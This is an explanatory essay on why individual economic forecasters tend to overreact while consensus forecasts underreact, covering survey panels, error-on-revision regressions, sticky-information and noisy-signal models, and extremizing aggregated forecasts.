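# Why individual forecasters overreact while consensus forecasts underreact

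## Forecasts, revisions and what it means to overreact

Every quarter since 1968, a panel of professional forecasters has answered a survey about where the US economy is heading. Economists use the answers to study whether people change their expectations too much or too little when news arrives. They find that an individual forecaster who raises a forecast tends to raise it too much, but when the panel's average forecast rises, it tends to rise too little.

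Forecasts of growth in US nominal GDP, the value of the country's output at current prices, show both individual overreaction and consensus underreaction. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) compared changes in survey forecasts of annual growth, made between 1968 and 2016, with the forecast errors that followed. For each percentage point by which individuals raised their forecasts, growth came in about 0.22 points lower relative to those forecasts. For each point by which the average forecast rose, growth came in about 0.56 points higher relative to the average. The standard errors are 0.07 and 0.21, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), a paper on how best to pool forecasts, cites the two findings in explaining why different panelists' errors move together.

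This is puzzling because the consensus is just the average of forecasts made by the same people, about the same variable, in the same quarters. If most of them overreact, it seems that the average should overreact too.

### Errors and revisions

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. A forecast revision is the new forecast minus the previous forecast of the same outcome. For example, if an economist predicts 4 percent growth in February and 5 percent in May for the same four quarters, the revision is +1 percentage point. If growth turns out to be 4.8 percent, the error of the May forecast is −0.2 percentage points. Predicting 4 percent for this year and, twelve months later, 5 percent for next year is not a revision, because the two forecasts are about different years.

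One such miss isn't evidence of overreaction, because something may have happened in June that nobody could have known in May. Forecasters overreact if, across many revisions, outcomes tend to fall below the new forecast after an upward revision and above it after a downward one. They underreact if outcomes tend to go further in the direction of the revision than the new forecast did. Economists measure this tendency as the slope of a line fitted to forecast errors plotted against revisions. The −0.22 and 0.56 for nominal GDP are two such slopes.

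Overreaction also differs from optimism. A forecaster whose forecasts are always one point too high, whatever the news, is biased but does not overreact. In the nominal GDP data, the average forecast was 0.30 points too high over the whole period, an error that is statistically hard to distinguish from zero.

The consensus forecast is the average of the individual forecasts at one date. Bordalo and colleagues use the mean, so the consensus error is the mean of the individual errors and the consensus revision is the mean of the individual revisions.

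### Signals and Bayesian updating

Forecasters revise their forecasts because they learn something new. Economists call this new information a signal if it bears on the outcome but comes mixed with noise. A private signal is information that only one forecaster has or attends to, such as a conversation with a client or a table on a public government website that no other forecaster read. A public signal, such as an official data release or a market price, reaches every forecaster, so they all receive the same noise.

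Private signals seem to matter a good deal in the nominal GDP forecasts. In an average quarter, only about 2 percent of forecasters left their forecast unchanged, yet in 77 percent of quarters fewer than four in five revised theirs in the same direction. Bordalo and colleagues take this disagreement to mean that forecasters see or attend to different news, or use different models to interpret the same news.

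Bayesian updating is the optimal way to combine a new signal with what one already believed. When the forecaster's uncertainty and the noise in the signal both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the rule is short:

new forecast = old forecast + G × (signal − old forecast)

The term in brackets is the surprise. The gain, G, is the fraction of the surprise that the forecaster should add to the old forecast. It equals Σ / (Σ + σ²), where Σ is the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty before the signal arrives and σ² is the variance of the signal's noise. Suppose the old forecast of growth is 4 percent and the signal points to 6. If σ² equals Σ, G is one half and the new forecast should be 5. If σ² is three times Σ, G is one quarter and the new forecast should be 4.5.

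So moving only part of the way to the signal is not a mistake in itself, and a forecaster with a poor signal should move very little. Overreacting means moving further than G implies. In the first case, a forecaster who moved to 5.5 would have overreacted, even though 5.5 is still short of the signal.

### Why the test works for one person and fails for an average

If forecasters make the best use of their information, that information can't be used to predict their errors. Suppose that when an economist raises a growth forecast by one point, growth regularly comes in 0.2 points below the new forecast. The economist knows the size of the revision when publishing it, so subtracting 0.2 points would make the forecast more accurate on average. The published forecast therefore didn't make the best use of the economist's information.

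In symbols, let x be the outcome and I everything the forecaster knows. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is E[x | I], the expected value of x given I. Its error is then zero on average whatever I happens to contain:

E[ x − E[x | I] | I ] = 0

The revision is the difference between two of the forecaster's own forecasts, so it is part of I and cannot be correlated with the error. The argument assumes that the forecaster wants to minimize squared errors and already understands how the series behaves. A forecaster who minds being too low more than being too high has reason to shade the forecast upward.

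In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf showed that a rational forecaster's successive revisions to a forecast of one event should fluctuate randomly, because anyone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it today. They examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 for this property. Conveniently, their approach can be used even before the event happens.

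None of this holds for the average forecast of people who know different things. Suppose two analysts both start from a growth forecast of 4 percent. One sees only news about retailers and the other sees only news about factories, both without noise. Good news about either sector adds one percentage point to growth, and bad news subtracts one. The two kinds of news are independent, and each is as likely to be good as bad.

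| Retail news | Factory news | Retail analyst's forecast | Factory analyst's forecast | Consensus | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Good | Bad | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad | Good | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad | Bad | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both analysts forecast as well as their information allows. When the retail analyst goes up to 5, growth turns out to be 6 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average error is zero. But whenever the consensus goes up to 5, growth is 6. The consensus error always equals the consensus revision, which gives a slope of exactly one. Neither analyst could have corrected for this alone. The retail analyst, for example, would have needed the factory news to know that the consensus was about to rise.

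Allen, Morris and Shin, in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, express the general point using the law of iterated expectations. The law holds for one person, since my best guess today of what my best guess will be tomorrow is my best guess today, but it fails for average beliefs. In the top row of the table, the average forecast of growth is 5. Yet each analyst, not knowing the other's news, expects the other to forecast 4 and the average therefore to be 4.5. The average expectation of the average forecast is thus 4.5, lower than the average forecast itself. Allen and colleagues use this failure to study asset prices in a market of fully rational traders, but it also explains why an average of rational forecasts need not behave like one rational person's forecast.

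Now suppose both analysts overreact, each moving 1.25 points on the news instead of one. When the retail analyst goes to 5.25, growth is 5 on average, so she overshoots by 0.25 on a revision of 1.25, which gives a slope of −0.2. When both get good news, the consensus also goes to 5.25, but growth is 6, so the consensus falls 0.75 short on the same revision, which gives a slope of +0.6. These slopes are close to the real ones for nominal GDP only because of the choice of 1.25, and the example isn't evidence about how forty real forecasters behave. But it shows that the two findings are compatible, since each analyst reacts too much to one piece of news and not at all to the other.

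It matters that the news is private. If both analysts had seen both pieces of good news and overreacted by the same 25 percent, each would have forecast 6.5, and the consensus would have overshot too.

### Two standards of rationality

"Rational expectations" can mean two things, and much confusion about these findings comes from mixing them up. *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) describes the economist John Muth's classic 1961 formulation, in which people know the model that governs the economy, observe the shocks that hit it, and use this knowledge to make the statistically best forecast. This formulation combines a claim about what people know with a claim about how well they use it.

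Full-information rational expectations assumes that every forecaster has all the available information and uses it optimally. Everyone then gives the same forecast, so the consensus equals each individual forecast, and nobody can predict the error of either from a revision.

The weaker standard drops the first claim and requires only that people make optimal use of the information they have, however little. The two analysts in the table, before they start to overreact, meet this standard but not the stronger one. People may even choose to have little information. In models of rational inattention, following every data release takes time and effort, so a sensible forecaster follows only some.

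The meaning of "overreact" and "underreact" depends on the standard used. An individual overreacts when they revise their forecast by more than Bayesian updating on their own information would justify. A consensus underreacts when it moves less than it would if every forecaster had everyone's information and used it well. The consensus can therefore underreact even when every forecaster is Bayesian or, as in the last version of the example, when every forecaster overreacts.

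The consensus would also lag if all the forecasters saw the same news and were slow to act on it. A positive consensus slope fits all of these explanations, and Bordalo and colleagues stress that we can't tell them apart without the individual forecasts. Those forecasts also make the weaker standard testable, because it implies a slope of zero for each person however scattered the information is.

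The full-information standard is often the more useful of the two for someone who reads only the consensus. That reader wants to know whether the forecast has moved far enough, regardless of who is to blame if it hasn't.

### Panels and platforms

A forecast panel is a group of people who answer the same questions at regular intervals. The oldest quarterly panel for the US economy is the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research ran from 1968 until the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. The respondents are private-sector economists who produce forecasts regularly (Croushore 1993), and about 40 take part at a time. Late in the second month of each quarter, they forecast the current quarter and the next four, so five successive surveys cover each quarter. The bank publishes the mean,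 the median and every individual response. It withholds panelists' names but gives each a confidential ID number, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so researchers can subtract a person's last forecast from the same person's new one. Bordalo and colleagues also use the Blue Chip survey, a monthly panel of around 40 large financial institutions whose names are public. In both panels, the median participant stays for about 16 quarters.

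A crowd platform is a website where volunteers post and update forecasts. Metaculus is one of the best known, and artificial intelligence is among its main subjects. A question there might be whether an AI system will pass a certain test before 2030, or on what date one first will. Forecasters answer the first kind with a probability and the second with a spread of probability over possible dates. The site scores them once the answer is known, and no one buys or sells anything, unlike in a prediction market. The definitions above apply with small changes. On a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 100 percent or zero, so a forecast of 60 percent on something that happens has an error of +40 points. On a date question, a positive error means that the event came later than forecast, and an upward revision is a move to a later date. The consensus on Metaculus is a median that gives recent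 forecasts more weight. Forecasters may revise at any time until the question closes, but a forecast stands until the person who made it changes or withdraws it, so the median can include forecasts from people who have not looked at the question since the latest news.

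## The regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) introduced the test that gives the slope of 0.56 for nominal GDP. The test shows whether a consensus forecast moves as far as full information would justify and, if not, how far short it falls.

### How the test works

For each quarter, the test needs the forecast revision and the error of the revised forecast. In both February and May, for example, the panelists forecast inflation from April to the following March. Suppose their average forecast was 3.0 percent in February and 3.4 percent in May. The revision is then +0.4 percentage points. If inflation turns out to be 3.9 percent, the error of the May forecast is +0.5 points, which researchers can compute only after the year ends and the statistics are published.

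Each quarter supplies one such pair, and the regression fits a straight line through them:

error = c + β × revision + ε

The intercept, c, absorbs any constant bias. The last term, ε, is the part of the error that the revision can't predict. The slope, β, is the error-on-revision coefficient.

As before, a positive β indicates underreaction and a negative β overreaction, while full-information rational expectations requires a β of zero. The size of β measures how strong the under- or overreaction is. If β is 0.5, a one-point rise in the consensus is followed, on average, by an outcome half a point above the new forecast. The consensus should have risen by 1.5 points, so it made two-thirds of the move it should have. In general, it makes 1/(1 + β) of that move.

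In the working-paper version of their study, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) ran this regression on US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010 and found a slope of 1.23 (standard error 0.50). When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation came in about 1.2 points above the new forecast on average, so the consensus had risen by less than half as much as it should have. Revisions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in errors. The slope in the published version is also about 1.2.

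### Why the revision and not something else

Economists had been trying for decades to predict forecast errors, usually with variables they suspected forecasters of neglecting. A researcher who tries enough variables will find one that predicts the errors by chance. And if oil prices, for example, predict inflation errors, forecasters may have reasoned badly or may just not have seen the data.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko tested four variables that had predicted errors in inflation forecasts before: past inflation, a short-term interest rate, the change in oil prices and the unemployment rate. Each predicted the errors again, but only unemployment still did when the regression also included the forecast revision. High unemployment still went with inflation below the forecast. The models below don't explain this result, and it may be due to chance.

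They also entered the new and old forecasts separately. If the revision is what matters, the two coefficients should be equal and opposite, and they nearly were, at 1.24 and −1.27. The level of the forecast alone predicted almost nothing, so a simple check for bias would have missed the problem.

### The slope under sticky information

In 2002, the economists Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed the sticky-information model, in which people gather information only now and then because doing so is costly. Each quarter, a randomly chosen share λ of forecasters learn nothing new and keep their old forecasts. The others learn all available information and adopt the full-information forecast.

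Let x be the outcome, Fₜ this quarter's consensus forecast of it, Fₜ₋₁ last quarter's consensus forecast of the same outcome, and Eₜ the full-information forecast. The people who don't update are a random sample of the panel, so their average forecast is just last quarter's consensus. This gives

Fₜ = (1 − λ)Eₜ + λFₜ₋₁

Solving for the full-information forecast gives

Eₜ = Fₜ + [λ/(1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁)

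The outcome equals Eₜ plus v, the effect of news that arrives later and that nobody can predict now. Replacing Eₜ with x − v and rearranging produces the regression:

x − Fₜ = [λ/(1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + v

So β = λ/(1 − λ), which gives λ = β/(1 + β). A slope of 1.23 implies that λ is 0.55. About 55 percent of forecasters would be using old information in any quarter, and the average forecaster would update every 1/(1 − λ) = 2.2 quarters, or six to seven months.

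### The slope with noisy private signals

In the other model, which follows work by Michael Woodford and Christopher Sims, everybody updates every quarter but nobody sees the economy clearly. The variable itself follows a simple process, in which a fraction ρ of this quarter's value carries over to the next quarter and a new shock is added. Each forecaster receives a private signal, equal to the variable's current value xₜ plus some noise, and applies the Bayesian rule with gain G:

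new forecast = G × signal + (1 − G) × old forecast

Across a large panel the private noise cancels, so the average signal is xₜ itself. For forecasts of the current quarter, the consensus is then

Fₜ = Gxₜ + (1 − G)Fₜ₋₁

Writing the left side as GFₜ + (1 − G)Fₜ and collecting terms gives

G(xₜ − Fₜ) = (1 − G)(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁)

Dividing by G leaves the error on the left and the revision on the right, with a slope of (1 − G)/G. The slope is the same for forecasts h quarters ahead, because forecasters multiply their estimate of the current value by ρ^h, which scales the error and the revision equally. The shocks that arrive in the meantime go into ε.

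Since β = (1 − G)/G, the gain G is 1/(1 + β). For inflation that is 1/2.23, or about 0.45. When inflation moves one point away from what the panel expected, the consensus forecast moves by 0.45 points, leaving a gap of 0.55 points. The ratio of the gap to the revision, 0.55/0.45, is the slope of about 1.2. The two models therefore lead to the same regression, with 1 − G in place of λ.

The estimated gain of 0.45 is very imprecise. A 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.25 to 2.2, which corresponds to gains between 0.8 and 0.3. The conversion also assumes that forecasters use their signals rationally and that the noise in those signals cancels out in the average. If all the forecasters rely on the same flawed statistic, the flaw remains in their average signal, and an ordinary regression gives the wrong slope. Coibion and Gorodnichenko checked for this by using only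 the part of each revision that earlier data could predict, and reached nearly identical conclusions.

### Other variables and other countries

One inflation series can't support much on its own, so Coibion and Gorodnichenko pooled many. In the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, they used five variables that go back to 1968 and then a wider set of thirteen, including consumption, government spending, housing starts, unemployment and interest rates. The forecasts ran from the current quarter to three quarters ahead. For other countries they used data from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys forecasters around the world. The working paper reports these slopes, with standard errors in brackets:

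| Consensus forecasts | Slope | Gain, if signals are noisy | Months between updates, if information is sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation over one year, 1969–2010 | 1.23 (0.50) | 0.45 | 6.7 |
| Five US variables, 1968–2010 | 0.39 (0.18) | 0.72 | 4.2 |
| Thirteen US variables, 1982–2010 | 0.65 (0.19) | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| Five variables in twelve countries, 1989–2010 | 0.69 (0.14) | 0.59 | 5.1 |

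Bordalo and colleagues summarize the published results for the thirteen US variables. Eight have significantly positive slopes, and the average is close to 0.7. Consensus forecasts of inflation, the most famous case, are thus also among the slower ones to adjust. Applying the inflation slope to every consensus forecast would usually correct too much.

All twelve countries have significantly positive slopes, from 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain. Slopes tend to be higher where the central bank is more independent of politicians, perhaps because people feel less need to watch it. The effect is small, though. Giving the US central bank as much independence as Sweden's would lengthen the implied time between updates by only half a month. Having an official inflation target makes no clear difference.

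### Which model fits better

Coibion and Gorodnichenko firmly reject equal slopes across the thirteen US variables. This contradicts sticky information, under which anyone who updates learns everything at once, so λ, and therefore the slope, must be the same for every variable. With noisy signals, slopes should differ. The slope should be lower for series whose shocks last longer, because today's signal is a better guide to the future and forecasters should give it more weight. It should be higher when signals are noisier. Both patterns appear in the international data, where persistence and noise together explain about 20 to 30 percent of the differences in slope.

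The sticky model also implies that forecasters often leave their forecasts unchanged. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, tested this on individual forecasts of GDP growth in 36 countries. In a typical three-month period, 80 to 90 percent of forecasters revised at least once. If more than half were using old information, as the inflation slope would imply, the figure should be below 50 percent. A looser version of the model might still hold, in which forecasters adjust their numbers constantly but rethink their view of the economy only occasionally.

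Other evidence fits the noisy-signal model less well. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, followed forecasts after specific shocks, such as a jump in oil prices or a surprise change in interest rates. The average error took between six months and a year to shrink by half. It shrank at about the same rate whatever the shock, as sticky information predicts, whereas forecasters with noisy signals should pay more attention to the shocks that matter most. But disagreement among forecasters mostly did not increase after a shock, as it should have if some had heard the news and others hadn't. Overall, noisy signals describe professional forecasters better, but neither model fits all the evidence.

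The forecast horizon may also matter. In the US data, Coibion and Gorodnichenko could not reject equal slopes for forecasts of the current quarter and forecasts up to three quarters ahead. *Beating the "Pros" with a Semi-structural Model of their own Inflation Forecasts* (Alves, Areosa and Carvalho, 2026) estimates that rigidity in US inflation forecasts rises from near zero for quarters that have already ended to 0.81 for forecasts more than two quarters ahead.

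### Sluggishness comes and goes

Both models treat the degree of rigidity as fixed, but it seems to depend on how volatile the economy is. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated the US slope separately for each quarter and smoothed the results. The slope fell through the turbulent 1970s, reached its lowest point in 1983 and 1984, and then climbed during the calmer decades that followed. It also falls in recessions, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero one to two years after a recession begins. A natural explanation is that forecasters pay closer attention when ignoring the economy would hurt them more.

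The attacks of September 11, 2001 are an extreme case of news that every forecaster saw, and the consensus overreacted to them. In August 2001, the consensus forecast for US real GDP growth over the year to the first quarter of 2002 was about 2 percent. In a special survey that October, it was −0.5 percent. By February, forecasters had reversed much of the cut. For the five long-running US variables, the slope is usually about 0.4, but it was about −0.5 over the three quarters after the attacks. This is only one episode, but it fits the earlier example of the two analysts, whose consensus would have overshot if they had shared their news.

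If the slope changes this much, a single estimate for forty years averages over quite different periods. The newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) reports a new study by Stillwagon in which the regression's conclusions reverse once the slope is allowed to change at certain dates.

### What a positive slope rules out

A positive slope rules out full-information rational expectations but not rational forecasters, because both derivations produce one from people who make the best possible use of what they know. Like the two analysts, panelists in the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* can't see the consensus revision when they submit their forecasts, though anyone who waits for publication can. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite Christopher Crowe's calculation that adjusting consensus forecasts for their latest revision would have cut the mean squared error by about 5 percent between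 2007 and 2009.

There is also direct evidence that people lack full information. *The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar, 2018) describes a survey of Swedish households that disagreed about recent inflation almost as much as about future inflation. Fully informed people would agree about past inflation. This evidence may not apply to professional forecasters, who presumably know last year's inflation rate.

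Still, a positive slope isn't evidence that forecasters are rational. Suppose a forecaster knows Eₜ but doesn't want to confuse clients by changing the story too often. She picks the forecast F that minimizes her expected squared error plus a penalty for revising:

(x − F)² + α(F − old forecast)²

At the minimum, her expected error is α times her revision. If everyone does this, the consensus slope is α, even though nobody is missing information.

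Coibion and Gorodnichenko looked for signs of such smoothing. In the Livingston Survey, a twice-yearly survey of economists, the slope for inflation was 0.45 among academics and 0.82 among commercial banks. They argue that smoothing would make the slope larger for academics, who forecast for the public, than for banks, which forecast mainly for their own use. I don't find this decisive, since the standard errors are 0.25 and 0.20 and a bank's economist also has to face colleagues. Their evidence from consumers is more convincing. Respondents to the University of Michigan's household survey are anonymous and have no reputation to protect, yet their average inflation forecast also has a positive slope, of 0.74. Individual forecasts offer a sharper test, because a forecaster's revisions predict her own errors if she smooths but not if she is Bayesian.

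### Do revisions predict later revisions?

An older test looks for the random revisions that Nordhaus and Durlauf expected of a rational forecaster. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast weakly efficient if past revisions predict neither its error nor its later revisions. The second half of this definition requires only three successive forecasts of the same outcome:

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ = c + b × (Fₜ₋₁ − Fₜ₋₂) + u

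Here u is the part of the new revision that the previous one can't predict. If b is positive, an upward revision tends to be followed by another. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of them. If the forecasts had been efficient, only about half of the correlations should have been positive.

Both models predict this too. Taking the sticky-information equation for this quarter and subtracting the same equation for last quarter gives

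Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ = λ(Fₜ₋₁ − Fₜ₋₂) + (1 − λ)(Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁)

The last term is the change in the full-information forecast, which reflects only this quarter's news. Last quarter's revision can't predict that news, so b equals λ. With noisy signals, b equals 1 − G by the same argument. With full information, b is zero. The coefficients from the two tests therefore satisfy β = b/(1 − b), and the inflation slope of 1.23 corresponds to a b of 0.55.

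Dovern and colleagues used this version for their 36 countries because GDP statistics are revised many times, and a researcher who needs outcomes has to choose which figure to treat as the true one. They compared forecast revisions over three months with those over the previous three. For average forecasts, b was about 0.5 in both advanced and emerging economies, equivalent to a β of 1, but it was considerably smaller for individual forecasters. Panelists in this survey probably know what their competitors forecast a month earlier, so they have less reason to ignore a trend in the consensus than panelists who submit without seeing others' forecasts.

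The test also suits questions about AI that may take years to resolve, but it compares forecasts only with later forecasts. A consensus that wandered at random, unrelated to the event, would pass with a b of zero. The error-on-revision test would detect this once the outcomes were known, with a β of −1, because every revision would have been noise.

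## Why averaging private signals makes a consensus sluggish

In the noisy-signal model, the average forecast falls short even though every forecaster makes the best possible use of a noisy signal and the noise cancels out across the panel. An example with round numbers helps explain why.

Suppose a large crowd forecasts a quantity x. At first, everyone knows only that x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so everyone forecasts 0. Each person then sees a private signal equal to x plus noise. The noise has a variance of 2 and is independent across people. The Bayesian weight on the signal is 1/(1 + 2), so each forecast moves one third of the way to the signal.

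If x is 1.5, one person might see a signal of 3 and forecast 1, while another sees 0 and stays at 0. The signals average 1.5 across the crowd, so anyone who could collect them all would know x exactly. But each person forecasts only a third of their own signal, so the forecasts average 0.5.

For a person with signal s, the revision is s/3 and the error is x − s/3. The signals have a variance of 1 + 2 = 3, which gives

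cov(x − s/3, s/3) = 1/3 − 3/9 = 0

The individual slope is therefore 0, as it should be for a Bayesian. For the consensus, the revision is always x/3 and the error is always 2x/3, so the slope is 2.

The person who sees 3 can't tell how much of it is noise. Noise accounts for two thirds of the variance of signals, so x averages only 1 when she sees 3, and she is right to discount her signal by two thirds. But everyone else does the same, and averaging the signals would have removed the noise anyway. The crowd in effect corrects for the noise twice, and the second correction removes real information about x.

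The shortfall grows with the number of people. In a crowd of N, the consensus slope is 2(N − 1)/(N + 2), which is 0 for one person, 0.5 for two, 1.5 for ten and about 1.86 for forty. Still, the sluggish consensus in the large crowd is more accurate than its individual members, with a mean squared error of 0.44 compared with 0.67 for each member.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, describe this problem as counting the prior too often. Each forecast in the example gives the prior mean of 0 a weight of two thirds, and so does the average, however many forecasts it includes. Someone who saw two people's signals should give the prior mean a weight of only one half, and someone who saw everybody's should give it no weight.

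### When forecasters share information

Now suppose that part of the information is public. Each person sees a private signal and a public signal, both with a noise variance of 4. Together these are as informative as the old signal, because precision (one divided by the noise variance) adds up, and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Individual forecasts are as accurate as before, and the individual slope is still 0.

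The best forecast gives each signal a weight of one sixth. If v is the noise in the public signal, the consensus is

x/6 + (x + v)/6 = x/3 + v/6

The private noise has cancelled, but v has not, because everybody saw it. The consensus error is 2x/3 − v/6. Its covariance with the revision is 2/9 − 1/9 = 1/9 and the variance of the revision is 2/9, so the slope is 0.5. The consensus now sometimes rises because x is high, in which case it hasn't risen enough, and sometimes because v is high, in which case it has risen too much. These two effects partly offset each other.

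| Share of precision that is public | Individual slope | Consensus slope | Mean squared error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.44 |
| A quarter | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Making a quarter of the information public halves the slope. But the consensus also becomes less accurate as its slope approaches the ideal value of zero, as the last column shows. When all the information is public, the consensus moves exactly as far as it should, but it is less accurate because the forty forecasters together know no more than any one of them.

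Bordalo and colleagues prove that replacing private information with public information in this way also lowers the consensus slope when forecasters moderately overreact. They suggest this is why consensus forecasts of financial variables tend to be less sluggish, since all forecasters see the same market prices. The explanation fits long-term interest rates, whose consensus slopes are close to zero, better than short-term rates, whose slopes are around 0.6.

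There is a general rule behind the table. If a Bayesian's revision can't predict her error, the covariance between her revision and the outcome must equal the variance of her revision. It follows that when everyone starts from the same forecast,

consensus slope = (average variance of individual revisions / variance of the consensus revision) − 1

In the example, individual revisions always have a variance of 1/3. The variance of the consensus revision is 1/9 when all the information is private, 2/9 when half of it is, and 1/3 when none is, so the slopes are 2, 0.5 and 0. An average can't vary more than its members typically do, so the slope can't be negative. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove a similar result without assuming normal distributions. They call a forecaster reliable if outcomes average x whenever she forecasts x, and show that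 any weighted average of different reliable forecasts stays too close to the prior mean.

So a group of Bayesian forecasters can produce consensus underreaction of almost any size, but can produce consensus overreaction only by chance. If the slope of −0.5 after the September 11 attacks was not due to chance, it needs another explanation.

### Private perceptions of public facts

Professional forecasters can have private information even though they mostly read the same statistics. Woodford (2001), in *Imperfect Common Knowledge and the Effects of Monetary Policy*, argues that the main constraint is how much information people can absorb, not how much they can access. In his model, firms set prices without knowing exactly how much people are spending in the economy as a whole. The figures are public, but because of this limit, each decision-maker perceives total spending with an independent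 error. Similarly, if forty economists each remember a published number imperfectly and in their own way, they in effect have forty private signals, and publishing the number more prominently or more precisely need not change that.

Woodford also lets the quantity keep changing, so people never know its old value for certain. Suppose x receives a permanent shock with a variance of 1 each period, and the noise variance is still 2. The gain then settles at one half instead of one third, because people are less sure where x was before and rely more on the new signal. After a shock of 1, the consensus rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The slope is 1. Everyone in this example updates every period, and the consensus would move even more slowly if some people left their forecasts unchanged.

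Prices in Woodford's model adjust even more slowly than beliefs about spending, because each firm wants a price close to what other firms charge and must guess what they believe. Like the two analysts, people on average expect the consensus to move less than it does. In the original example, when x is 1.5, they expect the consensus to be about 0.17, but it is 0.5. If firms care equally about spending and about each other's prices, Woodford's formula implies that prices close 39 percent of the remaining gap each period instead of 50 percent. This extra delay doesn't affect forecasters who care only about accuracy, because they don't need to guess what others think.

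### Why past consensus figures only partly help

Panels publish their averages, so each forecaster can see last period's consensus. In the version of the example where x keeps changing, anyone who knows how the others form their forecasts can use that consensus to work out exactly what x was last period, because the private noise has canceled out.

Once forecasters see the old consensus, they are uncertain only about the shock that has arrived since. Its variance is 1, so the gain falls back to one third. After a shock of 1, the consensus now rises by only 0.33 at first, but it reaches 1 in the next period, so the adjustment no longer has a long tail. The slope falls from 1 to 0.4. To bring it to zero, forecasters would have to see the current consensus before submitting the forecasts that go into it.

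In practice they probably learn less than this. A real panel is small, its members share some noise, and nobody knows exactly how the others form their forecasts. They may also not try. In *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, Crowe (2010) studied growth forecasts for many countries and found that the consensus gives too much weight to old public information and too little to new private information. He attributes this to averaging, not to irrational individuals, and finds that forecasters seem unaware of it. Bordalo and colleagues report that their model's predictions remain very similar when forecasters can see past consensus figures.

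### Extremizing

Someone who reads the consensus can correct it without changing anyone's forecast. In the original example, with only private information, the consensus is x/3, so multiplying it by 3 gives x exactly. Forecasting researchers call this extremizing. In general,

adjusted forecast = prior + a × (consensus − prior)

where a is greater than 1. The best multiplier, a, is one plus the consensus slope. If the prior is the previous consensus, extremizing is therefore the same as adjusting the new consensus for its latest revision.

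Most research on extremizing deals with probabilities. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each puts the probability that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because a fair coin lands heads twice in a row only a quarter of the time. With ten different flips, all heads, the combined probability should be above 99.9 percent, though each forecaster would still say 2/3.

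A common way to extremize probabilities is to convert them into odds and raise the odds to a power. For the two different flips, the right power is 2, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. Satopää, Baron and colleagues developed a method of this kind with one adjustable parameter in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), and used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

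Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, distinguish the effect of scattered information from a simpler one. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors in forecasts near either end mostly push them, and their mean, toward the middle. Taking the median avoids this effect but not the effect of scattered information, because all the forecasters hold back for what they individually don't know. In the example with x, half of the crowd forecasts more than x/3 and half less, so the median is as sluggish as the mean.

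Many methods push the average forecast away from 50 percent, but in theory they should push it away from the prior. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20 percent of days, so the prior is 20 percent. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30 percent, the forecasters have on balance seen signs of rain, and the adjusted forecast should be higher than 30 percent. Pushing it away from 50 percent would lower it.

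### How far to push

Tripling the consensus gives a perfect forecast when all the information is private, but makes the forecast worse when much of it is public. If half of the precision comes from public information, the best multiplier is 1.5, which reduces the mean squared error from 0.56 to 0.50. Tripling instead raises the error to 1, the same as always forecasting 0. If all the information is public, tripling raises the error to 2, because it magnifies noise that averaging doesn't remove.

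Satopää and Ungar found the same pattern in a simulation of five forecasters. They fitted weights and a multiplier on 10,000 simulated problems and tested them on 10,000 new ones. When the forecasters had entirely separate information, the fitted multiplier was 5.0. The best weighted average had a mean squared error of 0.70, and extremizing lowered that to 0.20, practically the lowest possible. When their information overlapped heavily, the multiplier was only 1.3 and the error fell from 0.79 to 0.78, although the lowest possible was 0.68.

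In the second case, a gap remains because no single multiplier can separate shared information from private information. One of the five simulated forecasters knew only the information all five shared. The ideal method adds up the other four forecasts, which counts the shared information four times, and then subtracts that forecaster's number three times. Similarly, in the example with x, when half of the precision is public, someone who sees both the public signal and the consensus can recover x exactly by multiplying the consensus by 6 and subtracting the signal.

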